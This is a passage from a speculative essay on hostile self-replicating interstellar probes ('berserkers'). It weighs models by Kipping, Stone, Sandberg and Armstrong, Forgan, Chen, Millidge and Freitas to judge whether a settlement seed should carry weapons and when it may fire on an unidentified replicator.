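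His correction assumes a constant danger, but self-replicating machines become more dangerous as they spread, so the Earth's date could matter after all. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues use the date as evidence in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They argue that humans appeared early compared with all the time in which advanced life could arise, and that fast-expanding civilizations would explain this. Such civilizations would fill the universe, so any species that sees an empty sky must have appeared before that happened. Tegmark and Bostrom took the Earth's date as evidence that destroyers are rare, while Hanson's team takes it as evidence that expanders are common enough to matter, so the date only weakly supports either view.

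Philosophers also disagree about whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose berserkers, where they exist, kill 90 percent of young civilizations. Our survival would then have been ten times as likely without them. Someone who counts survival as evidence should therefore reduce the odds of berserkers tenfold, while someone who discounts it because only survivors can ask the question should leave the odds unchanged. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues against the widespread view that estimates based on the historical record are biased because some catastrophes would have left no one to observe them. If he is right, a long quiet past is more reassuring than Tegmark and Bostrom allow.

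The selection effect does much less to explain why we hear nobody else, because we would still be here if some distant civilization had escaped the hunters and filled its part of the sky with signals. Luck could explain how we outlived hunters that usually strike within 75 years, but if hunters are sometimes late, other civilizations would also have had time to launch. The objection to slow hunters therefore still holds, unless intelligence is rare.

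### Berserkers somewhere in the universe

It takes far less for berserkers to exist somewhere than for them to have silenced the whole galaxy. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how many would be needed to fill the universe. In his model, each galaxy has a small constant chance λ per billion years of producing an "infection", which then spreads in every direction at a fixed speed. An infected region stops producing observers like us. Berserkers would have this effect, but so might a peaceful line of seeds that settled every star. The fraction of galaxies infected by today is

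*f* = 1 − *e*^(−*k*λ),

where *k* depends on how fast infections spread and when they could first arise.

If infections spread at a tenth of light speed and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one origin per million galaxies would be enough to infect half the universe by today. If they spread at near light speed, one per billion would be enough. Ten times as many origins would raise the infected fraction from 50 to 99.9 percent.

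How much we can learn from our galaxy being free of berserkers depends on how we reason from the fact that we exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. Even if berserkers filled 99.9 percent of the universe, all its observers would live in the remaining gaps, so we learn very little about how common berserkers are from finding ourselves in one.

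The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to theories with more observers. Kipping supposes that civilizations arise in proportion to infections, since civilizations cause them. The number of observers is then proportional to λ*e*^(−*k*λ), which is largest when *k*λ = 1 and about 63 percent of the universe is full. He adds that without infections, the self-indication assumption would predict a crowded universe, contrary to what we see, so something must be suppressing observers. He cautions that infections could be the cause, but so could other things.

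Even if infections are that common, a seed faces little risk from other galaxies for a long time. With one origin per million galaxies, the origins are typically more than a billion light-years apart. When half of all galaxies are infected, an uninfected galaxy has roughly a one in 5,000 chance of being reached in the next million years, according to Kipping's formula. A probe moving at a tenth of light speed could cross the Milky Way in that time.

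The danger within our galaxy depends on whether anyone has had a reason to build berserkers. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes one possible motive. Travellers approaching the Earth so close to the speed of light that their clocks run 10,000 times slow would see the whole history of human civilization in less than a year. A harmless species could become dangerous very quickly by their clocks, which would give them a strong reason to hide or to destroy young civilizations before they become a threat.

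Other considerations make berserkers less likely. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests that exploring billions of similar stars would teach a civilization little, and that fear of the machines might also deter it, much as Sagan and Newman argued. Ellery thinks that protecting the probes' instructions well enough would stop copying errors from building up, which would make accidental berserkers rarer. Neither consideration would prevent a single careless maker from producing berserkers.

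### Berserkers that our descendants might make

The arithmetic that makes an escape likely among 1,000 civilizations also makes a berserker likely among many settlements. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a civilization spread over a galaxy would eventually produce something able to destroy it, such as self-replicating weapons. If each of *n* independent settlements has a chance *p* of releasing a berserker in any century, the chance that at least one does so within *k* centuries is

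1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nk*).

Suppose there are 100 million settled systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of releasing berserkers. The chance that at least one does is about 10 percent in the first century, 63 percent over 1,000 years and more than 99.99 percent over 10,000 years. Spreading out protects a civilization from local disasters, but it also adds places where someone could start a disaster that spreads.

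Stone is certain that self-replicating weapons are possible and puts the chance that they could end a galactic civilization at 75 percent. He quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who wrote of such probes that "it only has to happen once". He thinks the most likely motive for releasing a danger on this scale is a wish to end immense suffering across the galaxy.

Stone is less sure in a sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, where his confidence that dangers on this scale are real and deadly enough ranges from 20 to 70 percent "depending on the day". He now thinks self-replicating spacecraft may be easy to defend against, unless someone releases them in uninhabited space where they can grow. The sequel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries of risk every century. Ord applies this to dangers that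 no one can defend against, such as vacuum collapse, and berserkers may not be one of them.

Stone's argument also requires the settlements to act independently. According to the sequel, if the same AI ran every star system, the settlements would all do roughly the same thing, and the chance of disaster would be close to either 0 or 1. Advanced civilizations might also converge on values that rule out berserkers. If there is a 60 percent chance that they all do so permanently, the chance of a berserker is at most 40 percent, no matter how many settlements there are or how long they last.

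The risk must also not fall too quickly. If the 10 percent chance in the first century halved in each later century, the chance of a release ever happening would be only about 18 percent. One commenter on the first post expected a superintelligence to be in control before anyone settled other stars, which could reduce the risk to almost nothing. Stone replied that the first mission might leave before then and begin an ungoverned expansion.

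The pledge is meant to make settlements alike in one respect, since every copy of the seed carries the same rule. But the rule that binds the seed and its copies doesn't necessarily bind the people in the civilizations they start. Those people could build machines of their own, and after a few thousand years they may have little in common with the seed's makers. Every copy would also carry any flaw in the pledge's wording, so many settlements could fail in the same way.

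A berserker from one of these settlements would start small, inside territory the seed's line already occupies, with technology its neighbours probably understand. Modest weapons would have a better chance against it than against an alien berserker that has been travelling for a million years, so Stone's argument is a stronger reason to arm a seed than the silent sky is.

### Designing a seed before anyone knows

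The makers must choose a design long before they can settle these questions. Berserkers from their own settlements give them little reason to arm the first seeds. With 100 settlements, Stone's arithmetic and the rate assumed above, the chance of a release is about one in ten million per century. That chance rises with the number of settlements, so the right equipment for an early seed may be wrong for its distant descendants. The main reason to arm the first seeds would have to be alien berserkers, for which the evidence is weaker.

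A low chance of alien berserkers does not settle the matter, though, because rivals may be just as rare. Suppose the seed's line has a chance *b* of meeting a berserker, and weapons would save it in a fraction *s* of those meetings. It also has a chance *r* of meeting a rival, and weapons would turn a fraction *d* of those meetings into disasters. If the losses are equally bad, weapons are worth carrying when

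*bs* − *rd* > *c*,

where *c* is the harm done by their weight and by the slower growth of the factory, measured on the same scale.

With *b* at one in 1,000, *s* at one in ten and *r* at one in 100, weapons can be worth carrying only if they would ruin fewer than one in 100 meetings with rivals. If aliens of every kind were 1,000 times rarer, that limit would stay the same as long as *c* was negligible. But *c* does not shrink as aliens become rarer, so in a nearly empty galaxy it outweighs both of the other terms, and the early seeds should not carry weapons.

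The makers could also postpone part of the decision. Stone's sequel suggests sending new instructions to the AIs that run distant star systems as knowledge improves. A seed could leave unarmed and build weapons if its makers, who would have larger telescopes, warned it of danger. But a warning sent from 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to arrive, and in that time a berserker that doubled every ten years could double 100 times if it had enough material. An enemy that captured the transmitter could also order every copy to arm itself or abandon the pledge.

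Each seed could instead judge the danger by searching its surroundings. If it initially puts the chance of a growing berserker nearby at 1 percent, and its search would detect one 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent. The search would probably miss a cold berserker that waits for radio signals. A seed can reduce the risk of attracting one by staying off the radio, but then it can't tell its neighbours about the pledge.

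## Whether defenders can stop self-replicating attackers

A seed may miss a berserker that later finds it, no matter how carefully it searches its surroundings. Weapons then help only if they can stop an enemy that copies itself, and such an enemy needs just one survivor to start again. *Hunters in the dark*, the poster by Sandberg and Armstrong, includes a formula for the number of guards needed to leave no survivors.

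### How many guards it takes

Suppose a civilization launches *N* probes into space where hostile guards lie at random, with an average of ρ guards per unit of volume. A region of volume *V* holds ρ*V* guards on average, and the chance that it holds none is *e*^(−ρ*V*). The formula allows for three occasions on which a guard could catch a probe, which might be its launch, its braking and its first attempt to copy itself. If guards can notice the probe from distances *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ on these occasions, it escapes only when spheres of all three sizes happen to contain no guards. Multiplying the three chances by *N* gives the expected number of survivors:

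*N* exp(−(4π/3)(*r*₁³ + *r*₂³ + *r*₃³)ρ).

This falls below one when

ρ > ln *N* / [(4π/3)(*r*₁³ + *r*₂³ + *r*₃³)].

For 4 billion probes, ln *N* is about 22.1. If guards can notice a probe from 50 AU away on each occasion (an AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and we count a solar system as a sphere of that radius, the result is 22.1/3, or about 7.4 guards per solar system.

Such a small number of guards is enough because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of *N*. A thousand times as many probes would require 2.3 more guards per system. But allowing one expected survivor is a weak standard, since it leaves a 63 percent chance that at least one probe escapes. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes about 12 guards per system.

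These figures assume that a guard can destroy every probe it detects. If each launched probe requires its own interceptor, Sandberg and Armstrong's figure rises from 7.4 to about 63,000 per solar system. A laser that can fire repeatedly is closer to the lower figure, while the higher one applies to a missile that destroys itself along with its target.

Detection range matters even more than the number of attackers, because the formula cubes it. If guards can see only 25 AU, each system needs 59 of them, and at 5 AU it needs more than 7,000. A range of 50 AU is plausible for a braking probe. A 50-tonne probe that slows from a tenth of light speed over ten years loses energy at an average rate of about 70 gigawatts. If all of that became visible light, the probe would have a magnitude of 21 from 50 AU away, which a good survey telescope on Earth can detect. If only 1 percent became light, finding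 it would take one of the largest telescopes. A cold machine inside a comet would be far harder to see, so guards that miss the braking may not get another chance until the machine starts to mine.

### When the guards are the peaceful side

In Sandberg and Armstrong's scenario, berserkers spread through the galaxy first and then guard against newcomers' probes. A seed would have to guard against berserkers instead, and the same formula applies with different inputs.

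A seed has no guards at the star where an alien berserker launches its probes, so it loses one of the three chances to catch them. But it has to stop far fewer than 4 billion probes. Suppose 1,000 probes head for its system and the guards can catch them either when they brake or when they begin to copy themselves. About 3.5 guards would reduce the expected number of survivors to one, and about 10 would reduce the chance of any survivor to one in a million. A fairly young factory could build ten lasers with good telescopes, and the seed could improve these odds by spacing them evenly instead of randomly.

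The defenders' odds are much worse if the attackers can destroy guards. If 4 billion probes face just enough guards to leave one expected survivor, and the attackers first destroy a quarter of those guards, the expected number of survivors rises to about 250. Deliberately built berserkers would shoot at the guards, though a newcomer's survey probes probably would not. The seed therefore needs spare guards and has to hide some of them, and a rival may find this concealment as alarming as the lasers.

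Guarding one system also does not stop berserkers from landing at unwatched stars, where they can multiply and send out larger waves. The seed would then have to add guards for as long as the waves keep growing. The logarithm keeps the number of guards small only while each guard can shoot at every probe in its range. Once thousands of probes arrive together, the guards don't have time to do that, and the number needed approaches one interceptor per probe.

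### Two equal fleets

Sandberg and Armstrong also simulated competition between two equally capable species of probe, using an agent-based model, in which each machine follows simple rules. The species with more machines tended to win, with an advantage roughly proportional to its numbers. The two species settled into separate territories, and because extra machines always helped, both had reason to keep building without limit.

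An advantage proportional to numbers is easier to overcome than a steeper one. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who modelled combat around the time of the First World War, argued that fighting strength grows with the square of numbers when every soldier can aim at any enemy. An army half the size of its opponent then needs soldiers four times as effective to match it, whereas under a linear rule it needs soldiers only twice as effective. A small arsenal of good weapons can therefore make up for some shortage of numbers, though not for an enemy that keeps doubling.

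The unlimited building is the worst part of the result for a seed meant to carry few arms. Under the guard formula, the seed could stop building at a certain number, whereas in the simulation any fixed number is safe only until the other side exceeds it. Two peaceful lines of seeds could escape this pressure by agreeing on limits, but that would not help against a berserker.

Because the territories are separate, most fighting may take place along a border. Systems deep inside the seed's territory would then need only a few guards to catch strays. But the first seeds would have no interior, because each would be alone at the edge of whatever its line had settled. They would need weapons the most, but their factories would be the smallest and least able to build them.

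### Prey that survive without being safe

Ecologists have studied a similar contest for a century using the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey change together. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Duncan Forgan applied them to probes that mutate and begin to consume related probes. He placed 500 stars in a ring around the galactic centre and let predator and prey probes travel between them along a network of links. Travel took longer between stars that were further apart.

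At each star, the number of prey *x* and the number of predators *y*, both in thousands, follow

d*x*/d*t* = *ax*(1 − *x*/*K*) − *pxy* + arrivals − departures

d*y*/d*t* = *exy* − *my* + arrivals − departures.

Prey copy themselves at a rate *a*, slowing as their population approaches *K*, the most the star's material can support. Predators catch prey at a rate *p*, turn them into new predators at a rate *e*, and break down at a rate *m*. Time is measured in millions of years. In Forgan's main example, *a* is 0.6, *p* is 1.333, *K* is 20, and *e* and *m* are both 1.

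The predator and prey populations at first rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years, then stabilize. Stabilizing takes 200 to 400 million years when few probes travel between stars. If prey reproduce faster at some stars than at others, the cycles continue. Forgan concluded that many prey survive throughout the galaxy, so predators cannot explain why we see no probes.

Forgan's numbers look much worse for the prey. Without travel, the predator population holds steady only when catching prey exactly makes up for predator breakdowns, which happens at *x* = *m*/*e*. In the example, that is 1,000 prey at a star that could support 20,000, or 5 percent. About 430 predators live beside them and eat some 570 prey every million years. That is slow by human standards, but Forgan assumed the underlying rates, and real predators might work much faster. The prey population survives because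 new copies replace the probes that are eaten, but no individual probe is safe, so the population's survival does little to help a seed with a civilization to protect.

The number of surviving prey, *m*/*e*, does not depend on how fast they reproduce. If the prey copied themselves twice as fast, the star would end up with twice as many predators and the same number of prey. So in this model, an unarmed seed cannot increase its numbers by copying itself faster. It has to make predators die sooner, which weapons could do, or catch fewer prey, which hiding or fleeing could do.

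Predators die out completely only when *m* is greater than *eK*. In the example, defenders would have to raise the predators' death rate 20-fold. Weapons that only doubled it would leave 2,000 copies of the seed at each star, permanently at war with the predators.

### Predators that can also mine

Forgan's predators starve when prey become scarce, as foxes do without rabbits, and this is what saves the prey. Chen and colleagues thought it unrealistic. A mutated probe has inherited the equipment for mining asteroids, and it would take a very specific mutation to make it eat nothing but other probes. They gave predators a second source of growth, *g*, from raw material, and let prey turn into predators by mutation at a small rate *u*. In the same letters as before, their equations are

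d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *pxy* − *ux*

d*y*/d*t* = *exy* − *my* + *gy* + *ux*.

Under the model's assumptions, raw material alone lets predators multiply faster than they break down (*g* > *m*), so they keep increasing even when there are no prey to eat. The prey can grow only while the predator population, *y*, is below (*a* − *u*)/*p*, which it eventually exceeds. In the numerical example, prey fall toward zero while predators grow exponentially, about as fast as the original probes would have grown without any mutation. The outcome is the same if the mutation happens only once.

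A berserker that mines is closer to these predators than to Forgan's, so Chen and colleagues' result is more relevant to a seed. But their model leaves out the distances between stars. Every predator can reach every prey, so the prey cannot escape by moving outward as they do in Wiley's argument. A better model would combine Forgan's network with predators that can mine. In that model, prey might die out behind the frontier while their descendants at the frontier stayed ahead of the predators.

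Chen and colleagues also advise against linking a probe's ability to gather material to its ability to recognise its relatives. Engineers might want such a link so that a probe that can no longer recognise its relatives stops gathering material. But a mutation that affected both functions might produce predators that eat only the original probes. The number of predators would rise and fall with their prey, and the total number of probes would stop growing exponentially. That is a failure if the aim is to fill the galaxy with probes of any kind. A seed's makers should be wary of this advice if they care what their probes do, because predators that starve without prey are much better for them than predators that can live on asteroids. They might therefore choose to include the link, as long as it usually disabled the faulty probe.

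### Letting the prey shoot back

Prey in these models never destroy predators, so neither model tests whether weapons would help. A simple change to the equations of Chen and colleagues gives some idea. Ignore further mutations, and suppose that both sides would grow at the same rate *a* if left alone. Let the seeds destroy predators faster than predators gain from eating seeds, and call the difference *k*. Then

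d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *pxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *ay* − *kxy*.

Multiplying the first equation by *k* and the second by *p*, and subtracting, gives

d(*kx* − *py*)/d*t* = *a*(*kx* − *py*).

A side's strength is its numbers multiplied by how effectively each machine kills, which is *kx* for the seeds and *py* for the predators. If *kx* is larger than *py* when the two sides meet, the seeds' lead grows exponentially and the predators die out; if it is smaller, the seeds die out. A seed line with a tenth of the enemy's numbers therefore needs machines more than ten times as effective to win. Sandberg and Armstrong found the same linear advantage in their simulation.

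Weapons therefore change the outcome from certain extinction to one that depends on the starting numbers. Ten armed machines that meet one newly landed berserker would win even if each was only a fifth as effective as the berserker. The same ten would lose to a hundred berserkers even if each machine was nine times as effective as its opponent. Against large numbers, a modest arsenal may only delay defeat. Continuing mutation would also keep producing a few new predators among the seeds' own copies, so the seeds could never give up their weapons.

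### What distance is worth

The equations treat an attacker and a defender as equals when they meet, but the attacker first has to cross space. Millidge bases much of his case for defense on the difficulty of that journey. An attacker launching a projectile at 90 percent of light speed has to supply all its kinetic energy, while the defender only has to push it sideways or blind its sensors, after which it will almost certainly miss everything. To land, an invader must also slow down, which usually means carrying braking fuel and accelerating that fuel as well.

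The anonymous web critique *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that the push takes a lot of energy. It estimates that diverting a billion-kilogram projectile, a rock about 90 metres wide, by 100 kilometres takes around 10²⁰ joules. But at 90 percent of light speed that rock carries about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, so on the critique's own figures the attacker uses more than a million times as much energy as the defender.

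The critique also overestimates the defender's warning time at about 4,000 seconds, which is how long the projectile takes to arrive from one light-hour away. The light that would reveal the projectile at that distance takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defender, leaving only 400 seconds to respond. The push must therefore be ten times as strong, but the attacker still needs about 100,000 times the defender's resources.

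Even with a favourable ratio, a young seed may not have enough power to defend itself. In 400 seconds, a gigawatt laser delivers 4 × 10¹¹ joules, which on these figures could divert a projectile of less than half a kilogram. The same laser could melt a 50-tonne lander in about a minute if the lander caught the whole beam. A small arsenal is therefore much better at stopping berserkers that have come to mine than at stopping anyone with a relativistic launcher. A newly arrived berserker has no such launcher yet. Given time, however, it could build thousands of small attack craft in the seed's own system, as noted in the critique, and distance would no longer protect the seed.

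Defenders also get more warning of attacks from farther away. Millidge puts the longest possible warning of a projectile from Andromeda at 250,000 years, if the defender sees the launch, though the exact figure at 90 percent of light speed is nearer 280,000. From ten light-years away, the warning is about a year, and a defender could easily mistake the launch for ordinary industry. Between neighbouring stars, where Millidge gives defense only a small advantage, lasers can also be aimed using more recent information, and the galaxy's dust and activity make projectiles harder to spot than in the empty space outside it.

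Millidge's case rests partly on incentives rather than on whether a defense would hold. He expects few wars between mature civilizations because an attacker would use more resources than it could gain. That might deter a rival, but a berserker isn't seeking a net gain. He accepts that an attacker willing to spend resources indefinitely could keep another galaxy under permanent siege. If that attacker can build each new probe from material that nobody else is using, losing more than the defender in each exchange slows it down but doesn't stop it.

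He also assumes two equally large and advanced civilizations, which makes his result circular, according to the critique. That objection is too strong, because assuming equal sides is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of distance. But his result doesn't apply to a seed with one factory facing machines that have already consumed several systems.

Wiblin's retelling of the essay reaches the same verdict in favour of defense, but it is not separate evidence.

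Sandberg, who co-wrote the poster, gave a less uniform answer in an earlier interview with Wiblin, *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*. He thinks war looks likely at some scales and unlikely at others. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. Someone on Mars is safer from Earth, because a missile takes months to arrive and the target can move. But once a civilization can travel well between stars, every solar system becomes easy to reach, and Sandberg doubts that several hostile parties could share one for long. He finds conflict across a galaxy hard to predict because it would take so long to arrange. At the largest scales he expects peace, because the expansion of the universe carries distant regions out of each other's reach.

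A seed would do most of its fighting inside a single solar system. By Sandberg's reasoning, distance gives it some protection from an enemy on another planet, but little from one as close as a satellite in the same orbit. The seed also arrives first, so it can finish its telescopes and lasers before a berserker gets there. The berserker must then brake in view of them and build everything from raw material.

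### Whether replicators could end a galactic civilization

Jordan Stone estimates a 75 percent chance that self-replicating weapons could end a galactic civilization. This reflects his assumption that destructive power will eventually exceed any defense. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, he observes that countries took thousands of years to build but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He also quotes a scenario in which one hostile probe copies itself around the galaxy and builds lasers that fire on any planet showing signs of technology.

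A commenter on Stone's post replied that this scenario is about killing civilizations before they become advanced. An advanced civilization could watch for replicators and destroy any weapons they were building before those weapons became dangerous. The commenter thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that attack has the advantage in space, mainly because a distant attacker must concentrate its energy on a small spot and the target can dodge. He said this was only one argument and that he wasn't very confident in it.

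The reply is stronger against Stone's nuclear comparison than it may seem. A missile reaches a city in half an hour, and the city can't move or hide. A self-replicating weapon has to spend years gathering material before it can destroy anything large, and it is weakest at the beginning. But defenders can exploit that weakness only if somebody is watching. Stone's sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, comes close to this position. He now expects physics to favour defense, though he finds it hard to say by how much, and he makes an exception for machines that grow in uninhabited space. A civilization that has settled the whole galaxy can watch nearly all of it, but nearly every star within an early seed's reach is uninhabited, so for the seed the exception covers most of the places a berserker might land.

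Stone also suggests surrounding star systems with massive fields of debris to destroy anything that approaches at close to light speed. Millidge similarly suggests spreading dust along the routes an attacker is likely to take. At 90 percent of light speed, hitting a one-milligram grain releases as much energy as about 28 tonnes of TNT. But placing one such grain for every square metre of a sphere 50 AU in radius would take about three-quarters of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. A young seed can't move that much material, and the dust would be in the way of the seed's own departing copies. The dust also wouldn't stop a berserker that had already slowed down to land, because at 5 kilometres per second the same grain strikes with about 12 joules, roughly the energy of a brick dropped from knee height.

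## Whether a defender can wait to be attacked

Defenders have their best odds against a berserker that has just landed, but at that point it has not yet attacked anyone. Under the pledge, a seed may destroy berserkers but may not attack civilizations, so its makers also need a rule for when a machine counts as a berserker. Waiting for the machine to attack first would lead to the fewest mistakes and frighten rivals least, but it would also let a berserker multiply until it attacked.

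### How far away a guard can be

Suppose a replicator lands 4 light-years from the nearest guard. Light from the landing takes 4 years to reach the guard, and a ship travelling at half the speed of light takes another 8 years to arrive. If the replicators double every year, the ship will meet 2¹², or about 4,000, machines. For a landing *d* light-years away and a doubling time of *T* years, the number of machines grows by a factor of 2^(3*d*/*T*) before the ship arrives. With a one-year doubling time, each extra light-year means eight times as many machines.

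The probe that Freitas designed in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980) multiplies much more slowly. Its 443-tonne plant lands on a moon of a giant planet and spends 500 years growing into a 346,000-tonne factory. The factory needs another 500 years to build its first probe, so the first copy leaves about 1,000 years after the landing. A ship that arrived in year 12 would find a single site of about 520 tonnes.

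Counting copies understates the danger, because the site starts growing long before it launches a probe. It grows by 1.3 percent a year, doubling every 52 years. Freitas calculated that if the site grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, it could build three probes every two years.

The next table gives the greatest distance from which a ship can arrive before a replicator has grown a hundredfold.

| Doubling time | Time to grow a hundredfold | Ship at half light speed | Ship at a tenth of light speed |
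|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 2.2 light-years | 0.6 light-years |
| 10 years | 66 years | 22 light-years | 6 light-years |
| 52 years (Freitas's factory) | 346 years | 115 light-years | 31 light-years |

The star nearest to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so help from there would take more than four years to arrive. If hostile replicators double every year, each system therefore needs its own guards. Freitas's factory replicates more slowly, so one base with slow ships could defend roughly 300 systems against it, if they lie as close together as those near the Sun.

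These distances are optimistic for the defender because they assume that it sees the landing. A braking lander looks about 25 million times fainter from 4 light-years than from 50 AU, which is too faint for any telescope in use today. If the replicator doubled every year and the guard noticed it only after it had grown a thousandfold, the delay would be ten years longer and the ship would meet about 4 million machines.

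### Freitas's study of runaway replicators

Twenty years later, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) examined a much faster kind of replicator. He asked how quickly microscopic robots that feed on living things could consume the Earth's biosphere, a scenario known as "gray goo", and whether anyone could stop them. He estimated that the simplest such robot would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed their growth, one robot and its copies could use up all the carbon in living things in a little over two hours.

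Robots drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to spread around the world from one point, although an attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million sites. Some of the designs Freitas considered use so much sulphur, a scarce element, that collecting it could make copying take up to 41 times as long.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of robots would release about 100 megajoules. At full speed, the robots would boil or burn their own food. To limit global warming to about 4°C, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection, they would have to spread their replication over about 20 months. Faster replication would cause more warming, so monitors would detect it sooner.

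The warning could still be short. Freitas also considered robots that float in the air and live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. Instruments could detect these robots once they blocked 1 percent of the sunlight, but three and a half hours later the robots would block all of it. Detectors a million times more sensitive would add less than 11 hours of warning. His proposed defenders would sweep the air with fine nets, which would take about a day. They would weigh only about a four-thousandth as much as the robots they removed, but someone would have to build and deploy them beforehand.

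The scenario most like a berserker attack has two phases, which Freitas calls Build and Destroy. The robots first multiply as quietly as they can, then stop multiplying and attack together. During the Build phase, defenders have three advantages. They can prepare overwhelming numbers in advance, they can concentrate on fighting while the enemy must also reproduce and hide, and wrecking a complex machine takes fewer resources than building one. Freitas thinks only advance preparation remains fully effective once the attack begins.

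He also gives a condition for keeping the enemy from increasing:

*M*(defenders) ≥ (*t*(destroy) / *t*(copy)) × *M*(attackers).

Here *M* is the total mass on each side, *t*(destroy) is the time a defender needs to find and destroy one attacker, and *t*(copy) is the time an attacker needs to copy itself. If copying takes a year and a defender of the same mass can destroy one attacker a day, about a dozen defenders could keep 4,000 attackers from growing in number, as long as the attackers didn't shoot back. Twelve years earlier, there would have been only about one attacker, and a single defender could have destroyed it in a day.

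Freitas recommended that satellites continuously monitor the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. He also called for direct sampling of land, sea and air, research on telling friendly robots from hostile ones, and an immediate moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list message, Finney (2000) thanked him for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly been general, but had several concerns about Freitas's paper. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply on the same list, objected that a real arms race would involve more devious strategies than the paper considers. For example, an enemy that knew guards were looking for heat might keep each of its factories small.

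Heat would give a seed less warning than it would give defenders on Earth. Freitas's 1980 factory uses about 5,000 megawatts at full size. If its 100-kilometre moon were as far from a Sun-like star as Jupiter is from the Sun, it would absorb roughly 390,000 megawatts of sunlight, so the factory would add only about 1 percent to the heat the moon gives off. The first machines to land use 18 megawatts. A guard in the same system might detect them as a warm patch on a cold surface, but a guard at another star would have little chance of doing so.

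Freitas's energy figure also suggests that a one-year doubling time is possible in an asteroid belt. A machine that weighs 10 kilograms per square metre of solar panel, and converts 30 percent of the sunlight into useful power, would collect enough energy to build another machine of the same weight in about seven months. Other steps may be slower. In the 1980 design, Freitas had trouble fitting electronics production even into 500 years.

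### Telling a berserker from a newcomer

On Earth, a defender could destroy any runaway replicator it found, because nobody has the right to turn the biosphere into robots. The false targets Freitas discusses are mostly bacteria, plankton and dust, so destroying a few by mistake would do little harm. But a seed that made the same kind of mistake might destroy another civilization's seed, which the pledge forbids.

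A young factory reveals little about its purpose. Freitas designed his probe for exploration, but it would dig a pit at least 20 kilometres in radius, collect fusion fuel from the giant planet's atmosphere and spend 500 years making mostly more of its own machinery. A berserker would need similar materials and would gain as much from growing first. The exploration probe would even do things that look sinister, such as burying three copies of its instructions in rock vaults on the far side of the moon in case a disaster destroyed the factory.

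Smaller operations might escape notice, since Ellery expects traces of asteroid processing to be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. He also suggests that a visiting probe might leave a gift in exchange for the resources it took, most obviously a universal constructor. Because such a machine can build anything, receiving one from an unknown sender would be alarming.

Asking the newcomer to identify itself helps only a little. A berserker could imitate a peaceful probe's greeting or replay signals from a seed it had captured. A faulty copy of the seed might send the right signals while treating related probes as material to consume, the failure Chen and colleagues describe.

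A better test would be for the seed to order the newcomer to stop building and let a small craft inspect it, because a berserker would have to give up growth to obey. If it could double its numbers every year, obeying for five years would leave it with one thirty-second of the machines it could otherwise have had. A newcomer that obeyed might still be hostile, but it would be no more dangerous after the pause than before unless it was also building somewhere else. A peaceful machine could fail the test if it couldn't receive or understand the order.

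### How often an alarm would be false

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that 1,000 unidentified replicators appear over a long period and 10 of them are berserkers. The seed orders each one to identify itself and stop building. Of the berserkers, 95 percent fail this test. Of the harmless machines, 5 percent also fail, because their receivers are broken or they don't understand the language. On average, 9.5 berserkers and 49.5 harmless machines fail, so a seed that fired on every machine that failed would destroy about five harmless machines for each berserker.

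Firing could still be justified if sparing a berserker did more than 5.2 times as much harm as destroying a harmless machine. Sparing one that could consume many systems might well do that much harm. But destroying a harmless machine could also start a war with the civilization that sent it.

Suppose the seed then retested each machine that failed, with the same accuracy, and the errors in the two tests were independent. Only about 2.5 harmless machines would fail both, along with 9 berserkers, so about 78 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice the errors would probably not be independent, since a broken receiver would make a machine fail both tests, and a berserker that passed as a newcomer once could do so again.

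Further testing also gives a replicator time to grow. During a one-year test, a replicator with a one-year doubling time doubles, while Freitas's factory grows by 1.3 percent. The seed can therefore investigate a slow replicator carefully, but it may have to decide about a fast one on poor evidence.

### Three rules for opening fire

The strictest rule would allow the seed to fire only after an attack. A rival mistaken for a berserker would be safe as long as it did not attack. Against real berserkers, the rule would give up much of the advantage that Freitas finds in striking during the Build phase. A berserker that built quietly for 20 years with a one-year doubling time could attack with a million machines. If it grew only as fast as Freitas's factory, it would expand by less than a third in that time, and the seed would lose much less by waiting.

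This rule protects the seed's line better than it protects the first seed to be attacked. The attack shows the other seeds what the enemy looks like. If the nearest sister seed is 4 light-years away, a warning can reach it in 4 years, while berserkers travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 40. The warning helps only if the first victim has time to send it. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* describes vessels so fast that their signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before they do.

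A broader rule would let the seed fire on any replicator that failed to identify itself in a system the seed's line had settled. Guards there could respond within hours or days, while a berserker was still one machine or a few. The rule would do nothing about berserkers growing in unsettled systems.

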